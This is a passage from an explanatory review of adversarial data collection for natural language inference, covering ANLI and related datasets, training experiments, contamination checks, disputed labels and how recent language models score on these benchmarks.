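To make 20 rounds feasible, Wallace and colleagues used only ten paragraphs, taken from old books on subjects such as yellow fever, the physics of sound and the life of Michael Faraday. One group of workers wrote hypotheses without a model. A second group tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and a third tried to fool one that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round, with two labels instead of three. Other workers checked every hypothesis, including those that hadn't fooled the model.

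For the test set, NLI researchers wrote about 1,000 new hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs without using a model. Wallace and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on the data each group had produced up to each round.

For the first four rounds, the ordinary data gave the highest accuracy. After that, adding more of it helped little, and the adversarial data overtook it. By round 20, the model trained on the third group's data was right 84.4% of the time. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the ordinary data gave about 79% accuracy. The model trained on data written against the fixed model scored between the two, and people scored 93.2%. The third group's data cost about twice as much per example, but Wallace and colleagues calculate that it was still better value.

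ALBERT, which wasn't a target, also did best after training on the retrained model's data, scoring 85.8%, compared with 84.6% for the fixed model's data and 83.1% for the ordinary data. The advantage therefore isn't limited to RoBERTa, though it is only about half as large for ALBERT.

The adversarial hypotheses were longer and more varied, and had fewer cues to the label. A RoBERTa model given only the hypothesis scored 75.4% on the ordinary data and 69.7% on the data from the retrained model. When a hypothesis shared more than 90% of its words with the premise, the label was entailment 54% of the time in the ordinary data and 47% in the adversarial data.

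None of this carried over to other texts. On HANS and MNLI's mismatched set, the models trained on the three groups' data all scored about the same as the model they started from.

One explanation is that the models memorized facts from the paragraphs. By the end, they had trained on about 700 hypotheses per paragraph. One training hypothesis correctly states that Faraday's mother was named Margaret, and one test hypothesis states that Margaret Hastwell was his wife. A model that had memorized the first could reject the second without using the paragraph. Memorization would also help explain why the hypothesis-only scores stayed so high. But all three models could memorize facts, so memorization alone doesn't explain why the adversarial data worked best. Its hypotheses may have covered more of each paragraph, or taught the model finer distinctions that it could apply only to familiar text.

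### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Adversarial training helped on tests with the same origin as the training data (ANLI, earlier adversarial questions, the same ten paragraphs) and on tests of skills that writers had often targeted to fool models, such as arithmetic. It helped little on HANS and reduced performance on most of the ordinary question sets.

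Training on other kinds of difficult data also produces narrow gains. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) reports on training with pairs that a language model had altered to change the label. Averaged over the six possible label changes, the model's error rate fell from 17% to 9% on the original set of altered pairs, but only from 15% to 12% on a new set.

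It would be simpler if a gain on one unfamiliar test predicted gains on others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, checked this with two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, which they trained on small samples of MNLI or SNLI and tested repeatedly during training. A model that improves at MNLI will tend to improve on everything, so they first removed that common cause:

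surprise on a test = actual score − score predicted from accuracy on the training task

They then correlated the deviations from expected scores on each pair of tests. If ANLI and HANS both measured the same general ability to reason, a model that did unexpectedly well on one should do unexpectedly well on the other. But there was no consistent pattern, and the correlation between two tests could be positive for one model and negative for another.

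The final scores also illustrate the problem. After training on 128 MNLI examples, the largest OPT model scored 89% on MNLI, 59% on HANS and 53% on ANLI, while the largest OLMo2 model scored 87%, 62% and 68% (chance was 50% on all three). The two models are nearly equal on HANS, but OPT's ANLI score, taken alone, would suggest that it learned almost nothing.

The number of rounds may matter too, but it is unclear how the 20-round result applies to ANLI. Adversarial data overtook ordinary data once writers had produced about 220 hypotheses per paragraph, or 2,200 in each group. ANLI has about 15 training pairs per premise, and the question-answering study had at most five questions per passage. If the crossover depends on how thoroughly writers explore each passage, both stopped well short of it, but if it depends on the total number of hypotheses, ANLI is far past it. Wallace and colleagues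 recommend a study that would settle this by collecting ordinary and adversarial hypotheses about many passages over many rounds.

The effect of adversarial examples may also depend on the task. A hypothesis can reveal its label on its own, while a question is less likely to reveal which words of a passage answer it. Adversarial writing may therefore have more of these cues to remove in NLI, and the harm seen in question answering may not occur there.

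### Other ways to avoid cues

If the aim is training data with fewer cues, there are alternatives to having people fight a model. Liu and colleagues had a language model and people cooperate. They started from MNLI and built their dataset, WANLI, in four steps:

1. They trained RoBERTa on MNLI and picked out the quarter of the pairs about which it wavered most during training.
2. For each of these, they found four pairs with the same label that RoBERTa represented similarly. They gave all five to GPT-3, an early large language model, which wrote new pairs on the same pattern.
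3. They kept the half of the new pairs about which RoBERTa wavered most.
4. Two crowdworkers labelled each remaining pair, and could also revise or reject it.

The measure of wavering in the third step is:

wavering = the largest, over the three labels, of the standard deviation of p(label) across training stages

If RoBERTa gives entailment probabilities of 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7 at four stages of training, the standard deviation is about 0.25. If it gives 0.9 every time, the standard deviation is zero. The standard deviation can be zero whether the model is always right or always wrong about a pair, so this method skips many of the confident errors that ANLI's writers were paid to find.

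One MNLI pair about parts with a 5% chance of being free of defects led GPT-3 to write a pair that follows the same pattern on a new subject. Its premise is "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and its hypothesis is "99 percent of the seats were occupied".

RoBERTa scored 89.3% on HANS when trained on WANLI's 103,000 pairs, 11 points more than when trained on MNLI and 9 more than when trained on ANLI alone. Training on WANLI also gave better results than training on MNLI on all seven other outside tests, including ANLI, where the score was 41.1%, still far below the 55.2% from training on ANLI itself. Adding MNLI to WANLI lowered the HANS score to 82.0%, so a large amount of ordinary data can make a model rely on a shortcut again. These results may partly depend on using RoBERTa both to select the examples and as the model trained on them.

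Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked people to edit existing SNLI pairs as little as possible to make a different label correct. For example, one premise describes a woman crouching on a river bank while washing dishes. The hypothesis "A woman washes dishes in the river while camping" is neutral, and deleting "while camping" makes it an entailment. Other workers edited only the premise, so the same hypothesis appears once with each label and a model can't infer the label from the hypothesis alone.

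BERT trained on the original pairs scored more than 30 points lower on pairs whose premise people had edited. Training on original and edited pairs together greatly improved its scores on both. But here too, the training and test data come from the same procedure, and later work found that edited pairs can also increase a model's reliance on negation.

In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) replaced the live model with linguists. Three groups of crowdworkers wrote hypotheses for five weeks. After each week, the linguists looked for cues in the data from two of the groups and changed the instructions. They banned five to seven words for each label and paid small bonuses for challenges, such as writing a hypothesis that shares no words with the premise. One of those two groups could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

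The linguists' advice made the data harder and weakened some of the cues. Models scored about 5 points lower on this data than on the third group's. The chatroom made no measurable difference. Parrish and colleagues found no evidence that models trained on the harder data did better on HANS or other outside tests.

Bowman and colleagues tried four more changes to MNLI's method and compared them with the 8,500 ordinary new pairs in the SuperGLUE experiment. The table below shows three of the changes. In the fourth, writers had to make a hypothesis that was true of one sentence but not of a similar one, which produced the worst transfer of all (69.2 for RoBERTa).

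| Method | Hypothesis-only accuracy, ordinary data → new data (%) | Effect of training on it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained live model (Wallace and colleagues) | 75.4 → 69.7 | Better on the same paragraphs, no change on HANS or MNLI |
| Language model writes, people check (Liu and colleagues) | 49.6 → 41.6 | Better on all eight outside tests |
| Whole paragraphs as premises (Bowman and colleagues) | 57.9 → 48.3 | SuperGLUE score falls from 72.2 to 70.3 |
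| Writers edit a copy of the premise (Bowman and colleagues) | 57.9 → 40.4 | SuperGLUE score falls from 72.2 to 69.6 |
| Writers edit a similar sentence (Bowman and colleagues) | 57.9 → 45.1 | SuperGLUE score falls from 72.2 to 70.3 |

The hypothesis-only figures come from different tests and models, so only the change within each row is meaningful. Removing cues doesn't guarantee better training data. Having writers edit a copy of the premise removed the most cues, but the resulting data worked less well as a warm-up than data from writers who started with an empty box. Bowman and colleagues suspect that the open-ended task encourages a useful kind of creativity, which outweighs the harm from the cues. WANLI's advantage may come less from its weaker cues than from its many examples of patterns that are rare in MNLI.

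Using whole paragraphs as premises alone lowered hypothesis-only accuracy by almost ten points, without asking writers to fool a model. Some of the difference in cues between MNLI and ANLI may therefore come from ANLI's longer passages.

### Training newer language models

Most of these experiments used RoBERTa and models of its generation, and some recent work still does. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) replaces the human adversary with a program that learns which kinds of failure to train on. The program is rewarded for making the model more robust and penalized if the model gets worse at what it could already do or needs a lot of data. A small RoBERTa improved from 75% to 81% on ANLI and from 55% to 72% on MNLI. RoBERTa normally scores much lower than 75% on ANLI and much higher than 55% on MNLI, so these gains aren't comparable with those of Nie and colleagues.

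In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) studied general language models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are both well behind the best models of late 2026. Such models can already do NLI when their prompt includes a few examples. The researchers trained them further on 10,000 SNLI pairs, then tried replacing up to 1,500 of those pairs with harder ones. They tested the resulting models on six difficult datasets, including the three rounds of ANLI.

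| Average on six hard tests (%) | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 64.8 | 76.9 |
| After 10,000 SNLI pairs | 59.6 | 65.9 |
| Some replaced by pairs the model got wrong | 59.4 | – |
| Some replaced by pairs the model was unsure of | 61.1 | – |
| Some replaced by long, complex pairs written by the model | 60.9 | 68.7 |

Training on SNLI raised the models' SNLI scores to over 92% but lowered their averages on the hard tests by 5 and 11 points. Training on pairs that GPT-4o-mini had got wrong, the closest equivalent to adversarial examples, didn't help. One researcher read 50 of these pairs, and 54% seemed mislabeled, compared with 4% of ordinary SNLI pairs and 24% of pairs the model was unsure of. ANLI's verifiers had to deal with the same build-up of writers' mistakes, but here nobody had filtered them out.

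The pairs that the model was unsure of worked better, and a larger set of 20 training runs confirmed the improvement. For Gemini, the best addition was pairs it had written itself, without an adversary, under instructions to make each hypothesis depend on several parts of a four-sentence premise. These pairs raised its scores by about three points on each ANLI round compared with training on SNLI alone.

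Even so, the harder pairs only reduced the damage from training on SNLI, and none of these mixtures brought either model back to its earlier average on the hard tests. Training on ANLI itself might have raised the models' ANLI scores, as it did for RoBERTa, but Stacey and colleagues didn't try it.

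## How do today's language models score, and what do the scores still show?

The models in the training experiments learned NLI mostly through fine-tuning, further training on thousands of labelled pairs. A general language model can also attempt NLI from a prompt alone. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction and the pair to judge, while a few-shot prompt adds some solved pairs. Scores from the three methods aren't directly comparable, because fine-tuning also teaches a model how one dataset's writers used the labels.

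GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was not fine-tuned on ANLI. With solved examples in its prompt, it scored about 34% on R2, barely better than guessing. Kiela and colleagues took its results as evidence that models were still far from human performance on the task. After that, developers of large language models mostly stopped reporting NLI scores.

### Six models in 2024

Madaan and colleagues filled part of this gap in November 2024 by testing three Llama 3.1 models, the largest with 405 billion parameters, and three models from the French company Mistral. All six were base models, trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions. The prompt listed the labels as lettered options, and the letter with the highest probability counted as the model's answer.

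Zero-shot scores were poor on SNLI, MNLI, HANS and R3 of ANLI, but not on αNLI, in which a model picks the more plausible of two explanations for a pair of events. A single solved example raised the other scores sharply, three or four gave most of the improvement, and scores levelled off at around ten. One example can hardly teach a model to draw inferences, so the poor zero-shot scores were probably due largely to the unfamiliar format.

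With examples in the prompt, the best models reached 80% to 90% on some of the datasets, but none got above 70% on R3. Larger models did better on nearly everything. Madaan and colleagues also trained two Llama-style models from scratch on two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The 70-billion-parameter model scored higher than a fine-tuned BERT on R3 after about 500 billion tokens, while the 8-billion-parameter model still scored at chance level on MNLI and SNLI at the end of training.

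Newer models have since overtaken all six, so the 70% limit describes only that generation.

### Scores from 2026

In November 2026, Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, tested six small and mid-sized models on R3. Unlike the base models, these had training in following instructions. The researchers wanted to know whether a prompt of limited length should hold a few long examples or many short ones. They reported macro-F1 instead of accuracy:

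F1 for one label = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's uses of a label that are correct, and recall is the share of pairs with that label that the model labels correctly. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and macro-F1 is the average F1 over the three labels. With balanced labels, a model that always answers "neutral" has an accuracy of 33.3% but a macro-F1 of 16.7%, because its F1 is zero on the other two labels.

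| Macro-F1 on R3 | Zero-shot | Best few-shot result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 60.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 60.5 | 64.1 |
| Phi-4 | 61.5 | 63.9 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 47.0 | 53.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.5 | 51.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | 45.5 | 50.4 |

Model size mattered much more than examples in the prompt. Without examples, the larger model in each family scored 13 to 16 points higher than the smaller one, while adding examples raised scores by 2 to 7 points. These gains somewhat overstate the benefit of examples, because each is the best result from several prompt set-ups. The length of the examples made no consistent difference.

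Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made the widest recent comparison. They used zero-shot prompts to score models on intact text, as a baseline for measuring the effect of damaging it. The last column gives scores on the 168 new pairs that language models wrote for the study in MNLI's style.

| Accuracy (%) | MNLI | ANLI, average of three rounds | New MNLI-style pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 71.8 | 77.9 | 98.2 |
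| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 | 98.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 63.6 | 98.2 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 | 99.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 57.7 | 99.4 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 55.6 | 98.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 51.4 | 98.2 |

Some models that score about the same on MNLI still score far apart on ANLI. The two OLMo 3 models, which differ in size but had the same training data, are half a point apart on MNLI and ten points apart on ANLI. Qwen3.8-27B scores about the same as both on MNLI but leads the larger OLMo by almost 14 points on ANLI.

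The later rounds are also still harder than the earlier ones. After a correction for the model's preference among labels, OLMo 3 32B scored 74.0% on R1, 61.1% on R2 and 56.8% on R3. The examples weren't written to fool OLMo, so the later rounds seem to be harder for models in general. Some of the decline could come from wrong labels, which make up a larger share of a target model's apparent errors when the model is better. Giving OLMo five solved examples raised its R3 score to 60.8%.

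Still, the table is a poor guide to which model is better overall. GPT-4o, from 2024, beats the much newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 14 points on ANLI, but DeepSeek ran with its reasoning switched off, which is not how people would normally use it for a hard problem.

A preference for one label lowers some of the scores too. If a model gives one label to a share s of the pairs, and only a share t really has that label, then:

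errors ≥ s − t

Muse Glimmer gave the same label to 63% of MNLI pairs, though no label is correct for more than about 35% of them. Overusing that label therefore accounts for at least 28 percentage points of its 33% error rate. DeepSeek gave one label to 52% of the pairs, and overusing it accounts for at least 17 points of its 26% error rate.

The prompt may have encouraged this. It listed three possible answers, that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, without a note that MNLI uses these words loosely. If a model applies "entail" in the strict logical sense, it has to reject many pairs that MNLI's writers thought were definitely correct. This is a guess, but it would also help to explain why Grok 4.7 scores so much lower on MNLI than RoBERTa-base, a small 2019 model that scored 87.8% after fine-tuning on MNLI and is very unlikely to be the better reasoner.

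*How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) lists a similar contrast. Fine-tuned T5 and DeBERTa models from 2019 and 2020 scored 92.2% and 91.1% on MNLI, while Llama 3.1 8B scored about 67% with a few examples in its prompt. In the paper's own tests of five small models, most models' scores changed significantly with the label of a single solved example, so the scores partly measure the prompt. An entailment example worked best.

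The newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models seem to have no published ANLI scores. Their results on other tests can't fill the gap, because the ANLI scores above only loosely follow a model's age and general ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, says success on ANLI often requires world knowledge, careful reading and several steps of reasoning. That description fits many of the pairs the linguist tagged, but a score doesn't show how often a model reasoned that way.

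Most current uses of ANLI involve smaller systems. *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (2026) used the second round (R2) as one of several general tests, and Boufouss and colleagues used all three rounds to compare text with graphs.

### Have the models seen the answers?

Both datasets have been public for years, so a language model may have met the test pairs in its training data. This is known as contamination. Madaan and colleagues looked for it by calculating, for each pair, the share of its tokens that belong to a run of eight tokens also found in the training data. They then set a threshold and compared two scores:

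estimated gain = accuracy on all pairs − accuracy on pairs below the threshold

Removing the contaminated pairs made almost no difference to the model's score, which should have fallen if the model had memorised answers. Nearly every ANLI pair shared at least one run of eight tokens with the training data, presumably because the premises come from public text. At the strictest threshold, the estimated gain on ANLI jumped, but so few clean pairs remained that the researchers attributed the jump to chance.

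The check needs access to the training data, so they ran it on the two models they had trained, not on the six whose scores they reported. The smaller model scored at about chance on MNLI and SNLI, so it could hardly have shown an effect there. The larger model's result is more useful, though it covers only one set of training data.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried another method on Qwen3.8-27B, hiding one word of a pair and asking the model to restore it. In the first attempt, it succeeded on 56% of MNLI pairs and 59% to 69% of ANLI pairs. These rates could overstate memorisation, because the hidden word often appeared in the other sentence and the model could copy it. When they hid only words that occurred nowhere else in the pair, success fell to 29% on MNLI and between 27% and 34% on the ANLI rounds. The model could still have guessed some of those words from context.

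They also searched OLMo's public training data for hypotheses of at least 13 words, and found 4% of those in MNLI and 1% to 4% of those in ANLI. This kind of search would miss reworded copies. Only the companies themselves can run it on GPT-4o and other models with secret training data.

So leaked answers probably don't explain the scores of the open models, but the evidence is thinner for the closed ones.

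### Model errors and disputed labels

Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the MNLI pairs that Llama 3.1 405B got wrong to see whether models could still improve on the dataset, and found some ambiguity in every one. In one pair, the premise is "of course you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is "Annexing Cuba is a great idea." The gold label is contradiction, but the model chose neutral, as did 31 of the 100 people who labelled the pair for ChaosNLI.

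In another, a speaker "thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's", and the hypothesis is that the speaker thought they would like working on Liddy's campaign the best. The model chose entailment, as did 66 of the 100 people. MNLI's label is neutral, so the answer counted as an error. (Neutral is defensible, since there may have been a third campaign.)

Sometimes a disputed label raises the model's score instead. "Sorry but that's how it is" is paired with "This is how things are and there are no apologies about it." The pair is labeled contradiction, so the model got credit for choosing that answer, but 48 of the 100 people chose entailment, more than chose any other label.

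This is weaker evidence than "40 out of 40" suggests. The published examples all come from ChaosNLI, whose MNLI pairs had already divided the original annotators. If the rest of the 40 also come from ChaosNLI, it is unsurprising that all of them are ambiguous. The researchers' result on ChaosNLI as a whole is firmer. The 405B model was often close to perfect where people agreed, and its accuracy fell as they became more divided. Larger models also assigned probabilities to the labels that were closer to the distribution of people's answers, but still much further from it than one group of people was from another.

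Results on the new pairs written by language models support the same conclusion. Grok 4.7 got 71.8% on MNLI and 98.2% on the new MNLI-style pairs, and Mistral Large 3 went from 80.7% to 98.2%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had discarded any new pair that a volunteer flagged as unclear or labelled differently from the writer. They also told the volunteers that an entailed hypothesis "must be true", which is stricter than MNLI's instructions. The models therefore do very well when doubtful pairs are removed and the labels are strictly defined. The new pairs are probably easier in other ways too, so the whole difference can't be attributed to MNLI's labels.

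More of the misses on ANLI could be real errors. Grok 4.7 missed 22% of the pairs. Even if one label in ten is wrong, which is the most pessimistic of the earlier estimates, bad labels would explain fewer than half of those misses. Some of the other misses will be pairs like the ones about limbo and lampposts, where the right label depends on how much background knowledge a reader may use. Counting the plain failures of inference would require reading a current model's ANLI errors one by one, and no such study seems to exist.

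### Does reasoning before answering help?

Many recent models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. Grok 4.7, which has the highest ANLI score in the table, can't run without reasoning, so there is no score to show how much the reasoning helped. Qwen3.8-27B came within 2.7 points of Grok with reasoning switched off. Grok answered only the first 400 items of each task, so a lead of that size could be sampling error.

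A better comparison would test the same model with and without reasoning first. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, did this with four sizes of Qwen1.5, an older model family, on Chinese tasks such as reading comprehension and detecting a writer's stance. They found that reasoning first hurts small models and helps larger ones, though the effect could be small and uneven. For the 7-billion-parameter model without extra training, reasoning raised the average score from 62.9 to 64.1. The model gained six points on a linguistics task but lost more than four on reading comprehension that needs common sense.

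Shi and colleagues think small models perform poorly because they analyse the whole text when the answer depends on one part of it, which gives them more chances to misread something. ANLI's long passages might cause the same problem, but the study included neither ANLI nor MNLI.

Reasoning can also be a target of training. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing the Boundary on Natural Language Inference*, trained models to reason about NLI pairs with a form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt earns a reward. The training then makes an attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

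advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at labeling a pair. Six are correct and earn 1, and two are wrong and earn 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 0.6 and each wrong one about −1.7. If all eight attempts are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that pair. The method doesn't need human-written examples of good reasoning.

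A model with 32 billion parameters, compressed to fit in 22 gigabytes of memory, beat the best earlier results on 7 of 11 adversarial test sets. When Miralles-González and colleagues reran the earlier system themselves, the new model beat it on all 11. This is good evidence that training of this kind can produce a strong NLI system, but it doesn't show how much the written steps contributed, because the model also had extra training on the task.

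A right answer also doesn't mean that the steps were sound. If only the final label is rewarded, as in the example above, a lucky guess after bad reasoning gets the same reward as a careful argument. A model can also write a convincing argument for an answer it already has. Shi and colleagues saw this when they had a language model produce explanations for their training data. Human raters judged the explanations significantly better when the prompt included the correct label. Because the model wrote those explanations to fit a given label, their quality can't show how it would have reached the label on its own.

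Nobody appears to have tested on ANLI or MNLI whether a model's written steps determine its answer. One way would be to alter a step, such as a date in a subtraction, and see whether the label changes. Until someone does this, a model's explanation is only suggestive evidence of how it handled a pair.

### What became of the moving target

When ANLI came out, Nie and colleagues said their method could make it "a moving target" rather than a fixed test that models would soon master. They also hoped it would challenge "as yet undiscovered models and architectures".

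The new rounds were to come from Dynabench, a website Kiela and colleagues built where people could try to fool live models at NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. In 2021 they announced that a fourth round of NLI collection had begun. They reported 170,294 examples across all four rounds, 1,029 more than the three published rounds contain, so the fourth was still very small.

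They also report a verified error rate of 33.24% for NLI, and say that rates like this across the four tasks clearly show that language processing is "far from solved". The figure seems to cover only the new round, since 342 errors in 1,029 examples come to 33.24%. It can't cover all four rounds, because the first three averaged 9.5% and a thousand extra examples would barely change that average. If so, writers were fooling the models about four times as often as in R3. But the passages, the target models and perhaps the writers were different, so the higher rate doesn't show that the models had got worse.

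A fourth round of ANLI doesn't seem to have reached the public. In 2021, Facebook AI announced *Dynaboard*, a new scoring system for the site, and still promised evolving benchmarks that "won't saturate". The accompanying paper, *Dynaboard* (2021), shows that the NLI leaderboard scored models on SNLI, MNLI and the first three rounds of ANLI. A year later, Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues called ANLI an "ongoing" project in *Dynatask* (2022). By then the site as a whole had run 38 rounds of collection and gathered 559,229 examples. It had also hosted other NLI work, including the 20 rounds that Wallace and colleagues collected on ten paragraphs.

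MLCommons, an industry association that runs widely used tests of computer hardware, later took over Dynabench's development. Its plans centred on DataPerf, a set of competitions to build better datasets and methods for working with data. The competitions could run on Dynabench's website, but they wouldn't give ANLI's annotators new models to try to fool.

Replacing the human writers with a language model could make it cheaper to continue collecting adversarial examples. In *VAULT* (2025), a language model writes hypotheses meant to fool a RoBERTa model, three other language models check the labels, and RoBERTa then trains on the pairs that all three accept. After this training, RoBERTa reportedly scored about 79% to 80% on ANLI. That is hard to reconcile with earlier work, in which a larger RoBERTa trained on ANLI itself scored between 44% and 74% on the three rounds. The checkers could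 also approve bad labels if they make the same mistakes as the writer.

Without new rounds, ANLI has become a fixed test based on the mistakes of BERT and RoBERTa. Comparisons among the language models in the 2026 table are fairer than those of 2019, because none of these models was a target and so none takes the direct penalty that RoBERTa did. But a model that shares more of RoBERTa's weaknesses will still score lower.

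The drawback is that researchers can no longer use ANLI to search for a current model's own weak points. Qwen3.8-27B scores 75%, so it still misses about a quarter of the pairs that the older target models got wrong. Confirmed errors by those models made up 9.5% of the hypotheses the writers produced, so Qwen's known failures are roughly 2 or 3 in every 100 hypotheses. Its failure rate on the rest is unknown because the test sets leave them out.
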